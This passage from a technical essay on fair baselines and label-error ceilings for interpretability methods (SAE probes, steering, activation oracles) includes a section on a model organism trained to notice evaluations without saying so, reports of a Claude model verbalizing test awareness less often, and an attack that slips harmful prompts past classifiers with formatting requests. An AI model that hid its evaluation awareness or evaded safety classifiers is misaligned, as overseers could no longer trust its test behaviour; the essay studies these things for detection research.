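They couldn't use the design for corrupted labels or shifted data, because the validation examples also had corrupted labels in the first case and had the same kind of prompt as the training examples in the second. In both cases they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe instead.

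Two of their other choices each favoured one side. They used average test scores to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use, which they admit leaked a little test information. This could only have helped the SAEs. But they also chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept spread over many latents at layer 20 might sit in two or three at another layer. Letting each method pick its own layer on validation data would have been fairer, though with such consistent results it probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

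### Reading the whole prompt

Kantamneni and colleagues say that some of their early conclusions favoured SAEs until they compared SAEs with proper baselines. Their clearest example starts with a result from Anthropic.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described Anthropic's 2024 attempt to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained one classifier on SAE latents and another on raw activations. The latents did best when the researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, the latents beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset, but on a dataset named "human", reading only the last token worked better.

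Max-pooling can help because the evidence may be in the middle of a prompt. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a prompt is harmful if both numbers are high at the same token. A harmful prompt has the activations (2, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and a harmless one has (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A probe that reads only the last token gets (0, 0) for both prompts. An SAE latent that adds the two numbers, subtracts 3 and sets negative results to 0 has the value 1 on the first token of the harmful prompt and 0 everywhere else, so its maximum over the tokens separates the two prompts. In a real model, later tokens carry some information about earlier ones, but not necessarily everything a classifier needs.

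Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations too, taking the highest value of each number separately across tokens. In the example, this gives (2, 2) for both prompts, even though no single token in the harmless prompt has both high values. Max-pooling suits latents because each one is supposed to mean something by itself, and a single number in a raw activation usually doesn't. The same pooling was therefore much less useful to the raw-activation classifier than to the latent classifier.

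Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that can look at the whole prompt in a way that suits raw activations. It learns two lists of weights, q and v:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) ÷ Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The list q determines how much attention aₜ each token gets, and the attention over the whole prompt adds up to 1. The list v then works like an ordinary linear probe. With q and v both equal to (1, 1), the probe puts 96% of its attention on the first token of the harmful prompt, which is the token that matters, and uses all of that token's numbers together. The harmful prompt scores 3.9 and the harmless prompt scores 1.9.

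On a random selection of the tasks, SAE probes that read the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues added the attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the researchers describe a sample of 60. Either way, the changes involve only a handful of tasks.

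Kantamneni and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Gallifant and colleagues, which reported that SAE latents did better than the baselines. The study pooled the latents over whole prompts and turned each one into an on-off value, while every baseline read a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off version, it did worse than using the original latent values.

Someone defending SAEs could still object to the 8.7% because the classifier on raw activations learned which tokens to use, while the one on latents only had max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention might help both kinds of classifier.

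One of Anthropic's results also remains unexplained. On a set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or written in codes such as base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite on unfamiliar prompts. The latent classifier's SAE was trained on a mix heavy in biology text, and the raw-activation classifier had no comparable pretraining. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't try an attention probe on Anthropic's data because they didn't have access to it. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, which seems right for a lead of 0.06 on one dataset.

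They also compared attacks on the classifiers. To exploit their misleading latent for academic formatting, they added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. For a baseline attack, they took the individual activations with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier and read the examples on which those activations were highest. This produced phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which hardly fooled either classifier.

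They concluded that latents are much better for finding attacks, but this baseline has the same fault as the pooled raw activations, since it treats individual activation values as meaningful on their own. A stronger baseline would be to read the examples that the classifier trained on the full raw activations rates as most harmless, much as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they checked whether a linear probe could reveal their punctuation fault.

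### Steering and detection on AxBench

Probing is only one use of an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so an SAE supposedly had a latent for every concept. Each method that learns from examples got 144 examples per concept.

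One baseline was difference-in-means, about the simplest method that uses activations. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Researchers can use the resulting direction to detect the concept, or add it to the activations to steer the model towards the concept. Other baselines were prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and several kinds of fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

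For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, based on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on the other two gets 3 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
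|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model (LoRA) | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing it by its published description gave a detection score of 0.695. Choosing the latent that best separated the 144 training examples, which the other methods already used, raised the score to 0.917. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection therefore came from poor descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

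However, 0.917 is almost the same as the 0.914 for word counts, which don't use the model's activations. One language model wrote the texts that contained the concept, and the model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a classifier based on word counts can learn the two models' writing styles as well as the topic. Even the best method that uses activations scores only 0.028 higher than word counts. The detection half of AxBench is therefore a weak test of what activations add, both for SAEs and for competing methods.

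Whether SAEs appear to succeed at steering depends on the baseline. They steered better than the linear probe, whose direction was excellent for detection but nearly useless for steering, so a researcher who compared SAEs only with linear probes could have reported a success. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on 59% of concepts, a modest lead, and prompting beat them on 94.5%.

Prompting had less tuning than the SAEs because it has no steering strength to adjust. For each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can still seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. A developer who wants a model to talk about baseball won't care about this advantage, so prompting is the right baseline for that purpose.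 But when a researcher changes a latent to check what it means, prompting can't replace that test.

### Later SAE results on AxBench

Other researchers have since raised the SAE scores, mostly by choosing latents better. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, nearly tripled SAE steering scores on Gemma-2-9B by using an "output score" to filter out latents that were unlikely to steer well. Among activation-based methods, SAEs scored highest at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the highest score at layer 20. If that highest score is the 0.630 from Wu and colleagues for ReFT-r1, the SAE score at layer 20 would be about 0.57, roughly half of prompting's 1.075.

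The filter also removes concepts from the test, since a concept paired with a bad latent drops out. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the same remaining concepts. The filter may not work as well elsewhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares its own filter with the output-score filter on 500 AxBench pairs from the smaller Gemma model. Its filter did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so even a 23% gain leaves SAEs far below the 0.731 that Wu and colleagues measured for prompting at the same layer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports gains from a different selection rule on three models, with the smallest relative gain on the largest Gemma model.

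Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag. After applying several filters, they kept up to 50 of the best latent-tag pairs and tried to steer towards those tags. On several of the forums, the SAE scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting.

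Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but their evidence is thin. They took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues' paper, *AxBench*, where LoRA had to steer towards different concepts. Prompting also improved with Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels, so LoRA might well have improved too. They tuned the SAEs harder too, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each pair. They wrote that Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents, but *AxBench* describes choosing a strength separately for each concept.

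Their result shows that some latents do what their labels suggest, which matters to a researcher who wants to trust a description. But the researchers chose the concepts to fit the latents, so the result doesn't show whether an SAE can steer towards a concept that a user needs.

### Activations described in words

Some newer methods describe an activation in words, or answer questions about it, without using latents. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to do this. It receives an activation from another model, usually the one it was fine-tuned from, along with a question such as whether that model believes it is being tested.

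These methods need a baseline that sees only the input text. Activations depend on the prompt, and a capable language model can often guess from the prompt what another model would be thinking about. If a prompt asks about enzymes and the oracle answers that the model is thinking about biochemistry, the answer is correct, but the researcher could have inferred it from the prompt. The oracle adds information when two models would react differently to the same text, or when a model knows or intends something that its prompt doesn't reveal. Comparing the oracle with a text-only baseline shows how much of its success goes beyond what can be guessed from the prompt.

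Researchers also need to know the true answer to score any of these methods. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) describes a model for which the answer is known. A model organism is a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it, and this one was trained to notice tests without mentioning them. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them less often on its own (2.3% against 11.0%), so counting mentions can be misleading.

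Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents described a fictional series of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believed they were being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for each prompt. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 5% of answers to HarmBench requests. The HarmBench rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said the model was under evaluation. When the system prompt said it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

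They then tested whether three kinds of method could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared: ten linear probes, 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle, and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely by averaging the effect of the later layers. They built all of these on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table shows the AUROC for the best version of each kind, just before the model starts to reason.

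| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle | Oracle without its fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

None of the methods was reliable, and on Triggers all of them were close to guessing. The ranking of the medians means little, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the oracle's best question by its scores on these same four test sets, so its median is somewhat inflated. There were also more than twice as many versions of the lens to choose from as of the probes.

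The baselines in this study are more informative than the ranking. The last column is the original model, which receives the same activation and question as the oracle but was not trained to read activations. Its median is 0.362, so the oracle's training appears to add 0.27. But that question was the one that worked best for the oracle. When Donnelly and colleagues gave the original model its own best question from the same 18, its median rose to 0.580 and the oracle's lead fell to 0.052. They concluded that the oracle adds at most a little information.

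Even a lead of 0.052 may overstate the oracle's advantage. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a score ranks the examples in the wrong order fairly consistently, so reversing the score gives a useful ranking. Reversing the untrained model's answers to the oracle's best question turns 0.196 into 0.804 and 0.294 into 0.706, and raises the median to 0.638, slightly above the oracle's. The oracle is still easier to use, because a user without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the untrained model's answers. But its lead is very weak evidence that its training uncovered something in the activations.

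The untrained model still receives an activation, so it isn't a text-only baseline. Donnelly and colleagues describe two closer approximations. On BBH, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. They also had a language model read the original model's reasoning on the same prompts and note where the reasoning mentioned that a prompt looked like a test question. These remarks correlated moderately with the sign (rank correlation 0.42). A stricter test would give a language model only the prompt, ask it the oracle's question, and report its AUROC next to the oracle's.

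The label also has weaknesses, because the sign mostly tracks exam-like formats and had a slight negative association with remarks about the intent behind a prompt. On AgentHarm, which gives the model tasks with tools, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A method that correctly detected awareness in answers without the sign would have lost points. Donnelly and colleagues still consider their setting easy in several respects, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and effectively reveals its awareness through the sign.

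### What a fair baseline needs

The imaginary team can check its comparison against four conditions before it trusts the result.

- Equal tuning: each method gets the same number of settings to try, and the choice of layer, of tokens and of question to ask all count as settings. If the team spends a week improving how the sparse probe reads whole prompts, it spends a week on the linear probe as well.
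- Equal data: each method gets the same labelled examples, including for choosing latents. Unlabelled text is harder to equalise, because a linear probe can't learn from it. If the dictionary trained on extra text about weapons, the team can train a second one on ordinary text and report both scores.
- Equal access: a method that reads the whole prompt competes with a baseline that also reads the whole prompt. A method that reads activations competes with one that reads only the text, and both get the same question and the same examples.
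- Selection on validation data: the team picks settings and methods without looking at test scores. If the test prompts come from an unfamiliar source, it sets aside a few of them for this purpose or names its method beforehand. The same care applies to the cases it reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that some studies of SAE-guided search analyse only the rewritten queries that worked, and recommends testing on queries that nobody selected.

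## How label errors limit the highest possible score

A team can tune its baselines fairly and still set a pass mark that no method can reach, because wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect detector. With the imaginary team's labels, the highest possible score was 0.97, and its raw-activation probe already scored 0.94, so a dictionary could beat the probe by at most 0.03. The team has to work out this limit before it decides how large a margin to require.

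### Random errors

Suppose labellers flipped a share η of yes-or-no labels at random, and a classifier gives the true answer with probability a. The classifier agrees with the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − η), and when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)η. Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = η + a(1 − 2η)

A perfect classifier has a = 1 and therefore measures 1 − η. With 10% of labels flipped, it scores 0.90.

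AUROC compares pairs, so it needs two error rates. Let α be the share of wrong items among those labelled positive, β the share among those labelled negative, and A the classifier's true AUROC. A random labelled positive and a random labelled negative can form four kinds of pair:

| The labelled positive is really | The labelled negative is really | How often | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
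|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| positive | positive | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| negative | negative | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| negative | positive | αβ | 1 − A |

In the two middle rows both items belong to the same class, so either is equally likely to score higher. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2

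*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result for the share of pairs that a classifier ranks wrongly. Setting A = 1 gives the highest possible score, 1 − (α + β)/2.

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a method with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of 0.8A + 0.1, so the highest possible score is 0.90. A raw-activation probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.86. If the gate requires a score 0.05 above the probe's, the threshold is 0.91, and even a perfect method fails. A method that scores 0.88 has a true AUROC of 0.975, so it would fail the gate even though it ranks half as many pairs wrongly as the probe (2.5% instead of 5%).

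The formula can also convert a measured score into the true one. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives an equivalent version for data in which some labelled positives are really negative, and the true AUROC is higher than the measured one whenever the measured one is above 0.5. The imaginary team's ceiling of 0.97 would correspond to 3% wrong labels in each class. Its raw probe then has a true AUROC of about 0.968 and its dictionary about 0.936, so the dictionary makes twice as many ranking errors. To score 0.02 above the probe on this test, a method would need a true AUROC of about 0.989, which means removing two-thirds of the probe's ranking errors.

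When one class is rare, even a low rate of label errors can greatly lower the highest possible AUROC. In a set of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, flipping 2% of the labels in each class marks 2 harmful prompts as harmless and 198 harmless prompts as harmful. Two-thirds of the prompts labelled harmful are then wrong, so the AUROC ceiling falls to about 0.67, although the accuracy ceiling is still 0.98.

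### Estimating the ceiling

The most direct way to estimate the share of wrong labels is to check a random sample carefully. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests ways of doing this on 30,908 ReImageNet images that have both original and corrected labels, which differ for 8.09% of the images. Its method needed about 1,400 checks to estimate that share to within two percentage points. The auditor can look at the result after every check and stop once the estimate is precise enough, but this nearly doubles the work, since an auditor who fixed the sample size in advance would have needed roughly 740 checks. An error of two points is also large if the baseline is only four points below the highest possible score.

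An easier way to estimate the error rate is to have two people label the same items and count how often they disagree. If each is wrong independently on a share η of items, they disagree on 2η(1 − η) of them, so 18% disagreement implies that each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority vote of three such labellers is wrong 2.8% of the time. But people who share a misunderstanding make the same mistakes, so their agreement can make the labels look more accurate than they are.

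For items with no clear answer, several labels are more useful than one. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) averages each item's labels into a number between 0 and 1 and estimates the best achievable AUC from these averages. If 80% of people would call a prompt harmful, even the best detector will disagree with one labeller in five.

Label quality can also differ between parts of a dataset. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, built a dataset for deciding whether a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking or only paused. A language model that accepts audio labelled the clips. To check it, one person listened to 197 clips without seeing any labels. Where two sources of evidence about a clip agreed, the labels were right 99.3% of the time, and where they conflicted, 93.5%. These groups make up 62.3% and 37.7% of the test set, so the estimated ceiling is

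0.623 × 0.993 + 0.377 × 0.935 = 0.971

The best detector scored 86.13%, about 11 points below the estimated limit of 97.1%, so Santhoshkumar concluded that label quality was not what held it back. He warns against treating 97.1% as a hard limit, because it comes from one listener and 197 clips. That listener mislabeled three of the clips. The outputs of all seven language models under comparison had differed from his labels in the same direction, and listening again showed that the models were right.

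The chosen model agreed with the listener on 97.5% of the 197 clips, which is about five disagreements. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%. This uncertainty hardly matters when there are 11 points of room above the baseline. If the baseline had already scored 94%, those clips could not have shown whether a better method was possible.

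### Errors that follow a pattern

These formulas assume that a mislabelled item looks like any other item of its true class, but labellers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of item. Suppose again that the detector is perfect and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. If labellers only get borderline prompts wrong, the harmless prompts they call harmful are the ones the detector scores highest among the harmless, and the harmful prompts they miss are the ones it scores lowest among the harmful. The ½ in the two middle rows of the table then becomes 1, and the AUROC ceiling rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If labellers only get the clearest cases wrong, the ceiling falls to 0.81. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) concludes more generally that the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether a classifier ranks the mislabelled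 items as well as the others.

Researchers who don't know which labels are wrong can calculate a range for the true AUC. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for risk scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where some labels are wrong because people reoffend without getting caught. For any assumed number of such people, it gives the lowest and highest possible true AUC. If these people tend to have high risk scores, the true AUC is higher than the observed one.

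A method can beat the ceiling by learning the labeller's mistakes. Suppose a labeller marks every prompt containing "kill" as harmful, including the one about the Python process, and 10% of all labels are wrong for this reason. A correct detector scores 0.90 accuracy. A detector that has learned to react to the word can score 1.00, so a gate based on accuracy would favour it. This matters for comparisons between probes and SAEs, because a linear probe trained on the same labeller's work can learn these mistakes, while a latent that a researcher chose by its description was not fitted to the labels.

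*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) compared two chat models' answers to the prompts in XSTest. A simple score measured how different the first 50 characters of the two answers were, and was meant to show when one model refused and the other did not. The score reached an AUROC of 0.985 against labels from a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judge's labels for the complete answers. The two sets of labels agreed hardly more than chance would produce (κ = 0.024, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword rule flagged 13 pairs, and in 11 of them the judge thought the models had made the same decision. The models' stock opening phrases drove both the score and the keyword labels.

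The Tamil dataset had a similar problem before the language model relabelled it. A rule had marked a clip as unfinished whenever the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript. The listener agreed with only 44.4% of those labels, because the segments reflected where a transcriber had pressed enter. Santhoshkumar also points out that a speaker can finish one sentence and intend to start another. Collecting more labels for whether the speaker intends to go on would therefore not have helped a detector meant to judge whether a sentence is complete.

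Software that searches for wrong labels usually can't find errors that all go in the same direction. It trains a model on the labels and flags items where the model disagrees, which works only if most labels are right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found frequent errors of this kind because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on those labels learned the wrong convention and applied it confidently, so the audit needed human reviewers.

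Another solution is to choose tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) generated problems such as matrix multiplications, where every entry is either right or wrong, because they were worried about judges whose mistakes correlate with the scores under test. This method removes label errors altogether, but only for tasks with a computable answer, so it can't be used to label harmful intent.

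### CoLA

Wrong labels can affect a comparison between an SAE and a probe, as the grammar dataset CoLA shows. A vote by three language models differed from about a quarter of CoLA's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues treated the vote as the correct answer and scored four things against it: the single SAE latent for ungrammatical text, a sparse probe with 128 latents, an ordinary linear probe, and the official labels. The single latent matched the vote about as well as the official labels and both probes did.

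The latent beat the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, but a gate that used the official labels would have hidden this, because each of the latent's correct answers there would have counted as an error.

The vote is also an imperfect answer key. In the original validation of CoLA, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. If errors were random and a quarter of the labels were wrong, the highest possible accuracy would be 0.75, and the measured difference between two methods would be half the true difference. If 13% were wrong, the highest possible accuracy would be 0.87, and the measured difference would be about three-quarters of the true one. Language models may also share ideas about grammar that native speakers don't have, and we can't tell from these numbers which estimate of the error rate is closer.

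Kantamneni and colleagues flipped training labels on purpose in one experiment, but this did not lower the highest possible score because the test labels were clean.

### How many labels would have to change

A team that can't relabel everything can still check how many label changes would reverse its result. In their refusal study, Weon and Kang did this for the gap between the AUROC measured against keyword labels and the AUROC measured against the judge's labels. On XSTest, 36 of the 450 labels would have to change to erase the gap. On AdvBench, changing four of the 520 would be enough, because the judge had found only three prompts on which the models made different decisions. They marked the AdvBench result as unstable.

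Thirty-six is 8% of the labels, which is not a safe margin given how much the judge's labels differed from people's. The judge labeled the models as disagreeing on 15.6% of the prompts that human reviewers also settled, while the reviewers did so on 2.8%. Agreement between judge and reviewers was low (κ = 0.266). Not every label change would shrink the gap, though. The researchers also calculated a stricter gap, in which the keyword rule reads only the text after the first 50 characters. When they removed the judge's positives at random to match the human rate, this gap rose only from 0.101 to 0.106 on average. But only 13 positives remained, and in three-quarters of the random draws their procedure returned no verdict.

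The same count would work for comparing a dictionary with a baseline. Suppose a linear probe gets 30 more prompts right than a dictionary out of 1,000, a gap of three percentage points. Each label changed from the probe's answer to the dictionary's narrows the gap by two prompts, so changing 15 labels, or 1.5%, would erase it. This is the worst case, since random errors would affect both methods, but CoLA did have labels that fit one method better than the other.

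*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) handles the problem more systematically, in a study of why people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. An automatic tagger supplied part of the data, and a hand check put its error rate at no more than 16.2% in one direction and 3.5% in the other. The study then relabelled a growing share of items, from none up to half, to find where the result stopped being statistically significant. That happened at 22% and 5% respectively, both above the tagger's estimated error rates, so the finding survived. According to the paper, errors related to the outcome could still shrink the effect to a negligible size.

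### Ceilings for correlations

Some scores are correlations, for example between a model's predictions and people's ratings. Here the ceiling depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that is real and not noise. Independent noise doesn't change how two quantities vary together on average, but it makes each of them vary more, and a correlation divides by how much each varies. The highest correlation that two noisy measurements can reach is therefore

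√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If ratings have a reliability of 0.81, a perfect, noiseless predictor correlates with them at √0.81 = 0.9. If the predictor's own reliability is 0.64, the correlation can be at most √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula for networks that predict people's ratings of how authentic an image looks. The paper estimates human reliability by splitting the ratings into two halves and correlating them, and the networks' reliability by correlating the predictions of separately trained copies. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares two ceilings based on agreement between raters, and notes that a model can score slightly above either one by chance because the data are finite.

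Neuroscientists have used such ceilings for over twenty years. They test AI models as theories of the brain by correlating a model's predictions with recordings, then dividing by a noise ceiling. Averaging n recordings of the same stimulus reduces the noise, so the ceiling rises with n:

noise ceiling = √(signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ n))

If signal and noise have equal variance, one recording gives a ceiling of 0.71 and four give 0.89.

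To estimate the highest possible score, or ceiling, researchers often split the recordings into halves and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full average is 2r ÷ (1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. With r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people often mistake the reliability for the ceiling. In this example, a model with a correlation of 0.75 would then seem to have reached the ceiling, although its score could still rise by 0.12.

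Maier and colleagues found that the usual estimates of the ceiling also come out too low when the response itself varies between recordings, as it does between different people's brains. One popular method estimates the ceiling too low so often that published models frequently score above it. Noise shared between recordings makes the estimates too high, because they treat it as signal. When researchers know only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. An interpretability team should take the same care, because an estimated ceiling that is too low can lead it to abandon a method that could still improve.

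Automated interpretability scores have a similar limit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) evaluates a neuron's description by having people judge whether inputs match it and correlating their answers with the neuron's activations. A neuron's activation on a given input is the same every time, so the noise comes from the raters. If the average rating had a reliability of 0.64, a perfect description could not score above 0.8. Estimating the correlation for a single neuron and description by the plain method would cost about $600 with three raters, so a team could measure this limit only for a small sample of latents.

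When a language model makes the predictions, its own errors, rather than the raters' noise, limit the highest possible score. The frozen controls of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. If, for illustration, the predicting model got 8% of its answers wrong at random, however good the description, the maximum score would be 0.92, and the two scores would correspond to 0.94 and 0.98 without those errors. The trained SAE's descriptions would then lead to less than half as many errors as the controls', a much bigger difference than the raw scores suggest. Without an estimate of the predicting model's error rate, a small gap between a trained SAE and a random one is hard to interpret in either direction.

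### Baselines that leave no room

Even with perfect labels, testing for superiority over a baseline like the harmful-intent probe, which scores 0.999, would be pointless. A gate can still test for parity, meaning that the new method scores below the baseline by no more than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.01, a dictionary at 0.995 would pass. Passing could be a good reason to keep the dictionary if it also offered something the probe lacks, such as readable parts, but it would not show that the dictionary detects harm better. A team that wants to test superiority needs harder prompts.

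*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) defines headroom as the range from a floor, the score that simple inputs such as word fragments already reach, to the best score that the full input allows. This ceiling depends on how much information the input contains, not on label errors, but both limits affect a gate in the same way. For a well-known set of probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations, the floor was 0.92 to 0.98 and the published probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the text alone was nearly enough to predict them.

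A different test set can give a probe more room to beat its baseline. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier that sees only the wording scores 0.97 to 0.99, so probes for whether a statement is true can barely improve on it. When Garg trained the wording classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its score fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

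Unfamiliar test data can also lower the ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which he could calculate both limits exactly. After a change in the data, the ceiling on a probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) for one internal quantity dropped from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's actual R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but it recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. A team that sets its pass mark on familiar data and applies it to unfamiliar data could reject a method for failing to find information that isn't there.

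Garg recommends choosing the target, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at any probe scores. Otherwise, researchers can choose a weak floor after seeing the scores and make the same probe look more impressive.

### Concepts without agreed labels

An error rate for labels is meaningful only if there are correct labels, and people may not agree on what counts as deception. A model can say something false because it is mistaken, because the user asked for a story, or because a system prompt told it to keep a secret, and a labeller who reads only the answer can't always tell which. Refusal ought to be easier to label because it is visible in the text, but in Weon and Kang's study, the judge and the human reviewers agreed poorly about when two models had made different decisions.

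Suppose one group of labellers counts role-played lies as deception, another doesn't, and the two groups differ on 15% of examples. A detector that matches the first group perfectly scores 85% against the second group's labels. On each disputed example, any answer matches exactly one group, so no detector can average more than 92.5% across the two sets of labels. Adding more labellers won't raise this limit, because the groups are using different definitions, not labelling carelessly. The team has to choose one definition or set a separate pass mark for each.

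Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by creating the concept themselves, for example by instructing a model to lie and labelling its answers by the instruction. The labels are then consistent, but a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lying, much as the first word of the prompt revealed the sign that Donnelly and colleagues had planted in their model. A ceiling near 1 on such a test shows that the labels match the instructions, but not whether a detector would recognise a model that lies without being told to.

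## Setting the pass mark, the sample size and the point at which to stop

Once the imaginary team has a fair baseline and an estimate of the ceiling, it knows how much a dictionary could improve on the baseline, but it still has to decide how much improvement would be enough.

### From costs to a margin

The margin should be the smallest gain that justifies the work the method takes. This is easier to calculate with accuracy than with AUROC. Suppose the team's detector screens 10,000 difficult prompts a month, half of them harmful. The linear probe on raw activations gets 91% of them right, and the ceiling is 97%. The six-point gap is about 600 avoidable errors a month. Each error takes staff about five minutes to sort out, and maintaining the dictionary would take about 17 hours a month. The dictionary therefore has to prevent about 200 errors a month to save as much time as it takes, which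 is two points of accuracy, or a third of the gap. If a missed harmful prompt were far worse than a false alarm, the team would have to count the two kinds of error separately.

Expressing the margin as a share of the gap makes it comparable across tasks, because a two-point gain is small where the probe scores 60% but impossible where it scores 96%. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set a margin of this kind when comparing SAEs trained from different random starting points. The baseline paired each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other, while the new method could combine several. Li required a gain of at least 0.19, a quarter of what the pairing left unexplained, and the new method gained 0.35.

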